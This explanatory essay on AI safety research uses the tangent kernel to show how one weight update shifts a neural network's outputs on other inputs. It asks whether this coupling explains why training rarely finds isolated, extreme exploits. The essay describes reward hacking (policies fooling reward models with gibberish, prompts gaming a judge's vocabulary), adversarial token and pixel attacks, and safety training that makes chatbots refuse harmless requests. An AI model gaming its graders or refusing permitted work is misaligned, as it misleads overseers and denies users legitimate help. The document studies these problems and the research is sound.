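# Why one weight update changes a neural network's outputs on many inputs

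## Changing the weights and changing the input: the question

A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each of its labels. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The output can be written $f(x, w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the full list of weights. The network uses the same $w$ for every $x$, so a change to $w$ that improves the output on one input will usually move the output on others as well. The coupling between two inputs is the degree to which a change made to improve the output on one moves the output on the other.

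Coupling is mostly helpful. Without it, training on some photographs of cats would not improve a network's outputs on photographs of other cats. Coupling may also explain a puzzle in AI safety. Someone who has a network's weights can often find a small change to one input that makes the network fail wildly on that input. Training changes the weights instead, and it seems to leave few failures that are this wild and limited to a single input.

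### Two searches with one tool

Training needs a measure of how bad an output is. This is the loss, $\ell(f(x, w), y)$, where $y$ is the output the engineers want. For a classifier the loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong. The training objective is the average loss over $N$ examples:

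$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i, w), y_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w L$ lists how fast this average rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, with step size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L(w)$$

One such change is a weight update. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD), but training is still meant to lower the average.

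The output also varies smoothly with $x$, so one can hold the weights fixed and follow the gradient in the input:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x \ell(f(x, w), y)$$

The sign is now positive because the attacker wants the loss to rise. An input attack like this one holds the weights fixed and changes one input until the network's output on it is extreme or wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said that attackers run "the exact same gradient descent" as trainers, only on a different variable. A step in $w$ can change the output on every input, and the training objective includes all $N$ of them, whereas a step in $x$ leaves the network unchanged and the attacker considers only the output on that input.

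Engineers train an image classifier on labelled photographs, adjusting the weights until it labels cats as cats. In Carlini's example of an attack, such a model labels a photograph a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced this weakness mainly to the linear behaviour of networks, and simple arithmetic shows why linearity would matter. If the output is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the output, which then rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,000 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the output rises by 15.

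For language models, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran both kinds of search against process reward models, networks that grade the steps of a written solution. In the attack, they kept the grader's weights fixed and searched for tokens to append to flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. On the smallest grader, 100 optimised tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and bits of formatting, raised the average reward from 0.237 to 0.954. In the training experiment, they used reinforcement learning, which updates a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The trained model reached rewards above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

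Tiwari and colleagues optimised the added tokens over a batch of solutions, and the tokens also worked on problems outside that batch, so the attack was broader than a search on a single input. The training experiment changed the weights of the model writing the solutions (the policy) and left the grader fixed. Since the policy's output is the grader's input, training the policy amounts to an indirect search over the grader's inputs, through weights that all the policy's answers share.

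### Exploits and isolated exploits

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without doing what the objective was meant to reward. Much of the literature calls the result reward hacking. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) separates the intended reward $R(x, y)$ for an output $y$ from the proxy reward $\hat{R}(x, y)$ that the optimiser receives, and averages each over inputs and outputs to get $J$ and $\hat{J}$. A step that raises $\hat{J}$ and lowers $J$ is a clear sign of an exploit, but an exploit can also raise the proxy and leave the real quality unchanged. Wahi reports that an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

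An exploit is isolated if it appears on one or very few inputs and behaviour on similar inputs stays the same. Suppose a grader has a bug that gives full marks to one particular wrong answer to one question. A model that gives this answer but handles similar questions as before has an isolated exploit. The exploit would be broad if the model instead flattered the grader in every answer. Either kind can be extreme, meaning that the output or its score is far outside the usual range.

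An isolated exploit barely changes averages such as $J$ and $\hat{J}$. Over a million equally weighted inputs, a gap of 10 points between proxy and intended reward on a single input changes the average gap by 0.00001. Finding such an exploit requires examining inputs individually, and calling it isolated also requires some notion of which inputs are similar. Similarity is fairly easy to define for pixels but much harder for text.

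### Is training an adversary?

Carlini recommends taking an adversary's viewpoint to estimate the worst case, because if someone who is trying to cause a failure cannot do so, chance will not do it either. But a successful attack proves only that a bad input exists, not that training would ever produce the corresponding behaviour.

One position in the alignment debate is that training differs in kind from an attack. Security engineers face opponents who adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. Gradient descent does not adapt to a defence, and it contains no intelligence looking for holes. On this view, a chatbot's adversaries are some of its users, who search for prompts that break it. The chatbot itself does not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Even pessimists accept part of this argument. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 comment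 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expected gradient descent to produce functions with "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, but assumed that gradient descent itself was neutral.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI saw more danger in the training process. Its post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". Training a system to raise a grader's score rewards it for exploiting the grader, whether or not the system is trying to do so. The post cites reward models that give high scores to gibberish, which is why engineers add a KL penalty, a training term that discourages a model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. It also cites FAR.AI's own work on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The researchers left KataGo's weights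 unchanged and trained a second player's weights against it. This training used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and it found an exploit severe enough for the second player to win 97% of its games.

FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning. In imitation learning, a model only has to match demonstrations. Exploiting a grader would not help it match them, and the nearest equivalent of an exploit is overfitting.

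A reader of the forum copy of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* objected that a fragile grader need not matter much if people keep labelling the policy's fresh outputs. They would notice each exploit and correct the grader, so fragility would just mean collecting more labels. The reply was that the number of labels might grow exponentially if most exploits need their own correction. The two sides disagree about coupling, because a correction to the grader is itself a weight update, and the number of labels needed depends on how far its effect spreads to other inputs.

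Calling training neutral seems merely descriptive, and it is compatible with FAR.AI's point. The update rule has no aim of its own, but when the objective is a flawed grader's score, it pushes in the same direction as an attacker would. This doesn't explain why a search through weights might end somewhere different from a search through inputs when both push in the same direction.

### The claim

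The coupling argument is an attempt at that explanation. It has three steps:

1. A network uses the same weights for all inputs, so a weight update made for one input spreads to others.
2. Because updates spread, an isolated exploit is costly. The weights must change so as to produce the exploit on one input and cancel the side effects elsewhere.
3. This cost is why training rarely produces an isolated, extreme exploit, while an attack on a single input readily produces an extreme output.

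A little arithmetic shows what the second step requires. Suppose an exploit lowers the loss on one example by $G$, while its side effects raise the loss on each of the others by $d$ on average. The training objective improves only if

$$G > (N-1)\,d$$

With 10,000 examples and a gain of 5, an average side effect of about 0.0005 is enough to cancel the benefit.

The argument depends on shared weights as well as a large $N$. In a lookup table with a separate weight for every input, the gradient for each entry is $N$ times smaller than it would be if that input were the whole objective, but no other input opposes it. With enough steps, training would settle on the exploit wherever the table's objective has one. Only shared weights make $d$ differ from zero, but they can make it positive or negative. If the same trick also works on other inputs, $d$ is negative and the shared weights reinforce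 the exploit. So the argument, if it is right, predicts broad exploits as much as it predicts the absence of isolated ones. It is also weak for inputs that are barely coupled. The tangent kernel, an inner product of weight gradients, measures this coupling for a small step.

The chain does not come from any particular author. The closest idea is a distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture. A direct optimiser searches for the best answer to a single case, as a chess program does when it explores moves. With enough computation, its behaviour can move arbitrarily far from what it did before. An amortised optimiser fits one function to a whole dataset and then applies it to new cases, so its behaviour on them is likely to stay near its earlier behaviour. An input attack resembles direct optimisation, and ordinary training resembles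 amortised optimisation. However, the essay's argument rests on the data and on limits on generalisation, and does not involve shared weights.

### Does training rarely produce them?

The "rarely" in the third step is a premise, and a looser version of it is false. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking a common problem. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness was to measure how long training takes to hack it.

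Training can also find extreme exploits. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) passed a policy's responses through a fixed random permutation of tokens and trained the policy on a reward model's score for the scrambled text. At the start, 1.125% of responses scored higher than a reference answer from GPT-5, and by the end all of them did. The mean reward rose from −18.15 to +43.78, compared with +17.48 for the reference answers.

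Other recent papers describe exploits that look similar to that one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that converge on a rewarded template whatever the input contains. In one chart-reading task that rewarded only format, reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes local shortcuts that turn into reusable patterns across tasks, and Wahi likewise writes that weight updates can make very unlikely behaviour "reusable across inputs". In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), the best model trained to find loopholes in a historical set of rules was also tested on two other sets. On each, it beat models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 points.

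So the premise is still plausible only for exploits that are both extreme and isolated. Even for those, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers mostly report averages, which would hide an exploit on one input in a million.

The word "readily" also needs qualifying. Carlini points out that text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot simply follow the gradient as with pixels. Tiwari and colleagues' optimised tokens raised the reward only from 0.287 to 0.352 with a larger grader from the same family, and lowered it with a third grader.

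Even if the narrow premise holds, coupling is not the only possible explanation. Training a classifier lowers the loss that an attacker raises, so the two searches have different objectives. In reinforcement learning, a policy receives reward only for outputs it produces, so an exploit it almost never samples will almost never be reinforced, whereas the gibberish policy had its 1.125% to build on. A KL penalty also discourages extreme behaviour. Finally, an attacker can spend hundreds of steps on one input, while training may visit each example only a handful of times. Any of these could keep isolated exploits rare in a network with hardly any coupling, so a convincing test would have to vary how strongly the inputs are coupled while holding the grader, the objective and the effort fixed.

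## How one gradient step reaches other inputs

Suppose a network has a single output $f(x, w)$, such as the score for "cat", and we train it for one step on one example $(x, y)$. Its output at another input $x'$ will usually change too, and a short derivation shows by how much.

The step changes the weights from $w$ to

$$w^+ = w - \eta\,\nabla_w \ell(f(x,w),y)$$

The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so the chain rule splits its gradient into a number and a vector:

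$$\nabla_w \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_w f(x,w)$$

The number $\partial \ell/\partial f$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the output at $x$ rises. For the squared error $\tfrac12 (f-y)^2$ it equals $f-y$, the amount by which the output is too high. The vector $\nabla_w f(x,w)$ lists how sensitive that output is to each weight.

When the weights change a little, the output at $x'$ changes by roughly the inner product of its own weight gradient with the change:

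$$f(x',w^+) - f(x',w) \approx \langle \nabla_w f(x',w),\; w^+ - w\rangle$$

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives the result:

$$f(x',w^+) - f(x',w) \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,K(x',x), \qquad K(x',x) = \langle \nabla_w f(x',w),\; \nabla_w f(x,w)\rangle$$

$K$ is the tangent kernel, often called the empirical neural tangent kernel because it uses the actual weights of a finite network. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) derives the result in this form and points out that the factor $-\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial f$ does not involve $x'$. The trained example sets this factor, so the kernel alone determines how the change in output varies across other inputs.

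Suppose the output at $x$ is 0.5 too low, the step size is 0.01, $K(x,x)=20$ and $K(x',x)=12$. The output at $x$ rises by 0.1 and the output at $x'$ rises by 0.06. The ratio of the second change to the first is $K(x',x)/K(x,x)=0.6$, regardless of the step size or the error. $K(x,x)$ is the squared length of a gradient, so it is never negative, and a small enough step moves the output at $x$ toward its target unless that gradient is zero. $K(x',x)$ can be positive, negative or zero. It is a sum with one term per weight, and a weight contributes only if both outputs are sensitive to it. The kernel is therefore zero between different entries of a lookup table, since each entry has its own weight.

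### The error in the approximation

The third line of the derivation ignores the curvature of the output as a function of the weights. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give the exact remainder for a language model. Their version concerns the log-probability of a text $Q$ after one step that raises the log-probability of a training text $D$. If $g_Q$ and $g_D$ are the weight gradients of the two log-probabilities, then

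$$\Delta \log p(Q) = \eta\,\langle g_Q, g_D\rangle + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\; g_D^{\top}\,\bar H\, g_D$$

where $\bar H$ is a weighted average, over the points along the step, of the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p(Q)$. Halving the step size halves the first term and cuts the second to roughly a quarter.

If $\beta$ is the largest curvature along the step, the second term is at most $\tfrac12\beta\eta^2\lVert g_D\rVert^2$. The first-order term therefore predicts the correct sign whenever

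$$\frac{|\langle g_Q, g_D\rangle|}{\lVert g_D\rVert^2} > \frac{\beta\eta}{2}$$

The left side is the size of the effect on $Q$ as a fraction of the effect on $D$. With a curvature of 100 and a step size of 0.001, the threshold is 0.05. The formula is then reliable for a text that receives 60% of the change, but it may get even the direction wrong for one that receives 2%. This is a problem for the coupling argument, which sums small side effects over a very large number of inputs, many of them only weakly coupled to the one in question.

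Errors also accumulate over many steps. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that the first-order term dominates over short stretches at small learning rates, and that common practices such as gradient clipping (capping the length of the gradient) limit the remainder, but acknowledges that higher-order terms can matter in the long run. The kernel also changes with the weights, which complicates any account of a whole training run.

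### Helpful, absent and harmful coupling

A change in an output may be good or bad for the loss at that input. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, work directly with losses. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the weight gradients of the losses on two examples, a step of size $\eta$ on the first changes the loss on the second by

$$\Delta \ell_2 = -\eta\, g_1\cdot g_2 + O(\eta^2)$$

If the inner product of the two examples' loss gradients is positive, a step on the first example lowers both losses, and the network has learned something from the first example that applies to the second. If it is zero, the second loss is unchanged to first order. If it is negative, the step raises the second loss, which is interference. Fort and colleagues call such pairs anti-stiff. They also use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which removes the effect of the gradients' lengths.

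For a network with one output, the inner product of the loss gradients factors into the two errors and the kernel:

$$g_1\cdot g_2 = \frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial f}\;K(x_1,x_2)$$

A large positive kernel between two inputs can help or harm training. If the outputs on two similar photographs are both too low, a step on one also improves the other. If one output is too low and the other too high, a step on either photograph makes the other's error worse. Interference is therefore worst between inputs that the network treats as similar but that need different outputs under the training objective. An isolated exploit is an example, since by definition it needs an unusual output on one input and ordinary outputs on similar ones.

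### A network small enough to work out

He and Su work out the kernel for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. This rule is the ReLU, and a neuron with a positive sum is active. The output is

$$f(x,w) = \sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max(0,\; w_r\cdot x)$$

where each $a_r$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ and training changes only the first-layer weights $w_r$. If neuron $r$ is active at $x$, the gradient of the output with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x$. If it is inactive, the gradient is zero. Taking the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, and using $a_r^2 = 1$, gives

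$$K(x',x) = (x\cdot x') \times \text{(number of neurons active at both inputs)}$$

The relative change is then

$$\frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)} = \frac{x\cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert^2} \times \text{(share of the neurons active at } x \text{ that are also active at } x')$$

For random weights this becomes a formula in the angle $\theta$ between the inputs. Let both inputs have length 1, so that $x\cdot x' = \cos\theta$, and draw each $w_r$ from a normal distribution with no preferred direction. The inputs $x$ and $x'$ fall on opposite sides of a random neuron's boundary with probability $\theta/\pi$. By symmetry, a neuron active at $x$ is therefore inactive at $x'$ with that same probability, and the share active at both is $(\pi-\theta)/\pi$. In a wide network the relative change is close to

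$$\cos\theta\;\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}$$

A linear network of the same size has no switching neurons, so its relative change is just $\cos\theta$.

| Angle between inputs | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The ReLU makes coupling more local, especially at large angles. A step on $x$ changes a linear network's output at the opposite input by the full amount in the other direction, but it doesn't change the ReLU network's output there because no neuron is active at both inputs. Near $x$, the ReLU makes little difference. The output at an input 10° away still changes by 93% as much as the output at $x$, so no single step on $x$ in this network can come close to changing the output at $x$ alone.

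The relative change is zero at 90° only when the network leaves out the bias, a constant that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. He and Su include a bias by appending a 1 to every input, which replaces $x\cdot x'$ with $x\cdot x'+1$. Two perpendicular inputs of length 1 then become vectors 60° apart, and the relative change is 0.33 instead of zero. With the bias, the relative change is zero only for opposite inputs and is never negative.

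For this network, the approximation error arises only when the step switches some neuron on or off, because the output is otherwise exactly linear in the first-layer weights. He and Su isolate the contribution of the neurons that switch and rely on an earlier result that these are a vanishing fraction of all neurons in a wide network. They present the calculation as intuition and leave a rigorous treatment to future work. The table describes random weights, so it applies at the start of training. Their experiments suggest that coupling is even more local with trained weights.

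### Why an input attack has no such term

An input attack changes $x$ and leaves $w$ fixed. A step raises the loss on the attacked input by about $\eta\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert^2$. The output at any other input $x'$ stays exactly $f(x',w)$, regardless of the size or number of steps, so the attack has no counterpart to $K(x',x)$.

An attacker may still want the same alteration to work on other inputs, as Tiwari and colleagues did when they optimised extra tokens over a batch of solutions. But those tokens affect another solution only when someone adds them to it, so the attacker chooses how far the change spreads. In training, the kernel determines how much a weight update changes the outputs on other inputs.

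### From one example to a batch

Real training steps average over a batch of $B$ examples. Since the derivation is linear in the gradient, the changes simply add:

$$f(x',w^+) - f(x',w) \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f}\,K(x',x_i)$$

Each example changes the output at $x'$ in proportion to its own error and its kernel with $x'$. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, derives a version of this relation for language models in which each example can have its own weight, whereas ordinary training gives every example a weight of $1/B$.

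The sum explains why an example's output can move away from its own label. Ren splits it into the contribution of the example itself and that of all the others. Suppose $x$ has a wrong label, its output is 1 below that label, and the kernel of $x$ with itself is 20. Ten correctly labelled neighbours each have a kernel of 12 with $x$, and their outputs are 0.5 above their labels. The example's own term pulls its output up with strength 20, while the neighbours together pull it down with strength $10\times 12\times 0.5 = 60$, so the output moves away from the wrong label. Once the neighbours' errors drop below about 0.17 each, their combined pull falls below 20 and the output starts to move toward the wrong label. Ren observed such reversals in trained classifiers.

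Updates on neighbouring examples would counteract an exploit on one training example in the same way. This effect is strong while the network is still learning the neighbours and almost absent once it fits them. Coupling could delay the exploit without preventing it, because updates on well-fitted neighbours counteract it only after it has begun to change the network's outputs on them.

### When an exploit pays

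In the first section, an exploit that lowered the loss on one example by $G$ improved the training objective only if $G > (N-1)\,d$, where $d$ was the average harm to the others. With a separate loss change $S_j$ for each other example $j$ (positive for harm), the condition for an exploit on example $i$ becomes

$$G > \sum_{j\neq i} S_j$$

The sum allows for a few close neighbours that suffer heavily and many distant examples that do not suffer at all.

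The first-order formula $-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$ is a poor estimate of $S_j$ when the network already fits example $j$ perfectly. The loss gradient $g_j$ is then zero, so the formula gives zero whatever the kernel. Any harm comes entirely from the second-order term. Under squared error, moving a perfectly fitted output by $\Delta$ increases the loss by $\tfrac12\Delta^2$.

A small calculation shows what this does to an exploit. Suppose a flawed label rewards an output at $x$ that is $c$ above the present one, and the network fits all other examples exactly. Move the output at $x$ by $\delta$, using only the weight change that a step on $x$ would make. Let $r_j$ be the relative change $K(x_j,x)/K(x,x)$, and treat it as constant. The gain and the total harm are

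$$G = c\,\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2, \qquad \sum_{j\neq i} S_j = \tfrac12\,\delta^2 \sum_{j\neq i} r_j^2$$

Making the full correction, $\delta = c$, gives a net gain only if $\sum r_j^2 < 1$. In the ReLU network without a bias, a neighbour at 60° contributes $0.33^2$, or about 0.11, to this sum, so nine of them cancel the whole gain. A neighbour at 10° contributes about 0.86, so two of them outweigh the gain.

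A sufficiently small $\delta$ always pays, however, since the gain grows in proportion to $\delta$ and the harm in proportion to $\delta^2$. The best choice is

$$\delta = \frac{c}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} r_j^2}$$

With nine neighbours at 60°, the exploit goes half the way, and with a thousand it goes about 1% of the way. In this simple case, coupling limits how extreme the exploit becomes but doesn't rule it out. This fits the narrow form of the claim, which concerns exploits that are both isolated and extreme.

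The calculation lets the weights move in only one direction. Later steps on the neighbours can restore their outputs while keeping part of the change at $x$, and a network with many weights may be able to do this easily. Training also doesn't check the inequality at each step. If a small batch happens to contain the exploit example, the update moves the network towards the exploit even if the average loss rises, and it takes other batches containing the neighbours to move it back.

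### The version for language models

A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. For an input $x$ it computes a vector $z(x)$ of $V$ scores, the logits, and converts them into probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, follow the change in log-probabilities at an observed input $x_o$ after a step on a training input $x_u$ with target token $y_u$. The derivation is the earlier one with the chain rule applied through the logits at both ends:

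$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. For the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the target, it equals $\pi(\cdot\mid x_u) - e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ has a 1 at the target token and zeros elsewhere. This gradient corresponds to $\partial\ell/\partial f$ and shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the target approaches 1.

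$\mathcal{K}$ is the tangent kernel, now a $V\times V$ matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the weight gradients of logit $i$ at $x_o$ and logit $j$ at $x_u$. It turns a push on the logits at $x_u$ into a push on the logits at $x_o$.

The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ is $I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities at $x_o$, from each logit's change. This is needed because probabilities must sum to 1, so raising every logit equally doesn't change them.

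An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how the factors combine. Suppose the model assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at $x_u$, and the first token is the target. Then $\mathcal{G} = (-0.8,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. If training changes only the final layer, which multiplies an internal vector $h(x)$ by a matrix, the kernel is $h(x_o)\cdot h(x_u)$ times the identity matrix. If $\eta\,h(x_o)\cdot h(x_u) = 0.1$, the logits at $x_o$ change by $(0.08,\,-0.05,\,-0.03)$. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at $x_o$, the weighted average of these changes is $-0.021$, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of about $0.101$, $-0.029$ and $-0.009$. The first token's probability at $x_o$ therefore rises from 10% to about 11%, even though the step did not use $x_o$.

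Ren illustrates the formula with a classifier of handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changes the output for an image of a 0. The effect on the 9 is interference, because the step strengthens a wrong label.

A full response contains many tokens, and the model predicts each of them from the prompt and the tokens before it. Chlon and Huang write the total effect on a text $Q$ as a double sum over the tokens $t$ of $Q$ and the tokens $s$ of the training text $D$:

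$$\Delta \log p(Q) \approx \eta \sum_{t,\,s} \mathcal{G}_t^{\top}\,\mathcal{K}_{ts}\,\mathcal{G}_s$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_t$ and $\mathcal{G}_s$ are the gaps between prediction and target at the two token positions, and $\mathcal{K}_{ts}$ is the kernel between those positions. Texts that have little in common overall can still interact through a few pairs of positions. If the terms cancel or the gradients are perpendicular, nothing transfers to first order. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as an example of perpendicular gradients.

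*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect of one example on another is symmetric, because an inner product is the same in either order. To first order, a step that raises the log-probability of one example changes the log-probability of a second by the same amount as an equal-sized step on the second would change the first. If a step towards an exploit lowers the log-probability of a good answer on another input, an equal-sized step towards that answer lowers the exploit's log-probability by the same amount. Ordinary training data therefore suppresses an exploit to the extent that the exploit would damage the model's outputs on that data, and gives no protection if the exploit would leave those outputs unchanged.

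The kernel is hard to compute at this scale. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the matrix for a single pair of positions has ten billion entries. Researchers usually estimate the matrix's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm indicates how strongly two inputs could interact, but not whether the interaction helps or harms.

Under reinforcement learning or optimisers other than plain gradient descent, a step on one input still changes the outputs on others, but the formula differs. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) studies models that use the majority vote among their own answers as a reward. In that setting, a step moves the logits by $\eta K\xi$ to first order, where $\xi$ is the push that the reward exerts on them. The common optimisers Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's gradient. If the rescaling is a fixed matrix $D$, the kernel becomes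 $JDJ^{\top}$ instead of $JJ^{\top}$, where $J$ is the matrix of the logits' gradients with respect to the weights. Two inputs can be strongly coupled under one optimiser and weakly coupled under another, so a kernel computed from plain gradients may be a poor estimate of the spillover from a model's actual training.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* to explain why safety training makes chatbots refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but refusal rates also rose above 20% on harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a Python process. The normalised kernel between the toxic prompts and these harmless ones was high throughout training, as the formula would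 require.

They then tried to lower the kernel before the safety training by freezing the later layers and training the earlier ones to give the two kinds of prompt different internal vectors. The same safety training then produced fewer unnecessary refusals and kept most of its benefit. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the extra stage also taught the model a distinction it could use in other ways. The 250 harmless prompts used in that stage came from XSTest, which was also one of the test sets, so the results on the other test sets are more informative.

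## What an isolated change costs over a full training run

Later updates on similar inputs can undo an update's side effects while keeping part of the intended change, so the one-step formula does not show how far the weights must move, or how long training must run, to complete an isolated change. If the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training, we can calculate both exactly.

### When the kernel stays constant

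In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Their theorem covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. The initial weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of incoming neurons. As the layers widen, the initial kernel approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw, and it stays there for any finite training time. A very wide network can change its output while each weight moves only slightly, which leaves the weight gradients almost unchanged. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU because of its kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues suspect that the result also holds for the ReLU, and they used it in their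 experiments.

Training that comes close to this limit is in the kernel regime, which many papers call lazy training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a network in this regime behaves like a model that is linear in its weights (though not in its inputs):

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w_0) + \langle \nabla_w f(x, w_0),\; w - w_0\rangle$$

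Here $w_0$ is the list of initial weights. For squared error and a small enough step size, the gap between the network and the linear model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. This holds throughout training, as long as no training example's gradient is a combination of the others' gradients in the limit.

Lee and colleagues also tested networks of finite width. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), closely tracked its linear version. The match improved with width and worsened as the training set grew. When the loss was the negative log-probability, the match could also become much worse late in training.

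For the linear model, Lee and colleagues give the weight change at every moment in closed form. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of output changes that the training examples call for, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between the examples, and $J$ the matrix with their weight gradients as rows, so that $K = JJ^{\top}$. Under squared error, training ends at

$$w - w_0 = J^{\top}K^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \lVert w - w_0\rVert^2 = \Delta^{\top}K^{-1}\Delta$$

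No smaller weight change produces the same outputs. If $\Delta$ has a 1 for one input and zeros for the rest, the right-hand formula gives the isolation cost, which is the squared size of the smallest weight change that changes that input's output by 1 and leaves the other chosen outputs fixed.

### Two similar inputs

Take two inputs whose weight gradients both have length 1, and let $\rho$ be the kernel between them, which is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If $x'$ did not matter, a weight change of length 1 along the gradient at $x$ would raise the output there by 1. To leave the output at $x'$ fixed, the change must be perpendicular to the gradient at $x'$. The part of the gradient at $x$ that satisfies this has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the weights must move a distance of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the isolation cost is

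$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix determine the speed. Each is a pattern of output changes that training corrects independently of the other patterns. With two inputs, one pattern moves both outputs up together and has eigenvalue $1+\rho$. The other moves them apart and has eigenvalue $1-\rho$. If $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. An isolated change is an equal mixture of the two patterns, so the outputs have moved by

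$$x:\;\; 1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-(1+\rho)t} + e^{-(1-\rho)t}\right), \qquad x':\;\; \tfrac12\left(e^{-(1-\rho)t} - e^{-(1+\rho)t}\right)$$

At $\rho = 0.93$, the output at $x$ has risen by 0.54 and the output at $x'$ by 0.43 when $t$ reaches 1.8, so the exploit is broad at this stage. The rest of training slowly separates the two outputs, and the one at $x$ doesn't reach 0.95 until $t$ is about 33.

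| $\rho$ | Angle between inputs | Isolation cost | Time for the output at $x$ to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.33 | 60° | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.93 | 10° | 7.4 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 1.7° | 50 | 230 |

The angles are from the previous section's ReLU network, which has random weights and no bias. Its coupling is more local than a linear network's, so its isolation cost is lower. At 10°, the linear network's isolation cost would be 33.

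### Many neighbours

Suppose $m$ neighbours all have a kernel of $\rho$ with $x$ and with one another. Inverting the kernel matrix gives an isolation cost of

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{(1-\rho)(1+m\rho)}$$

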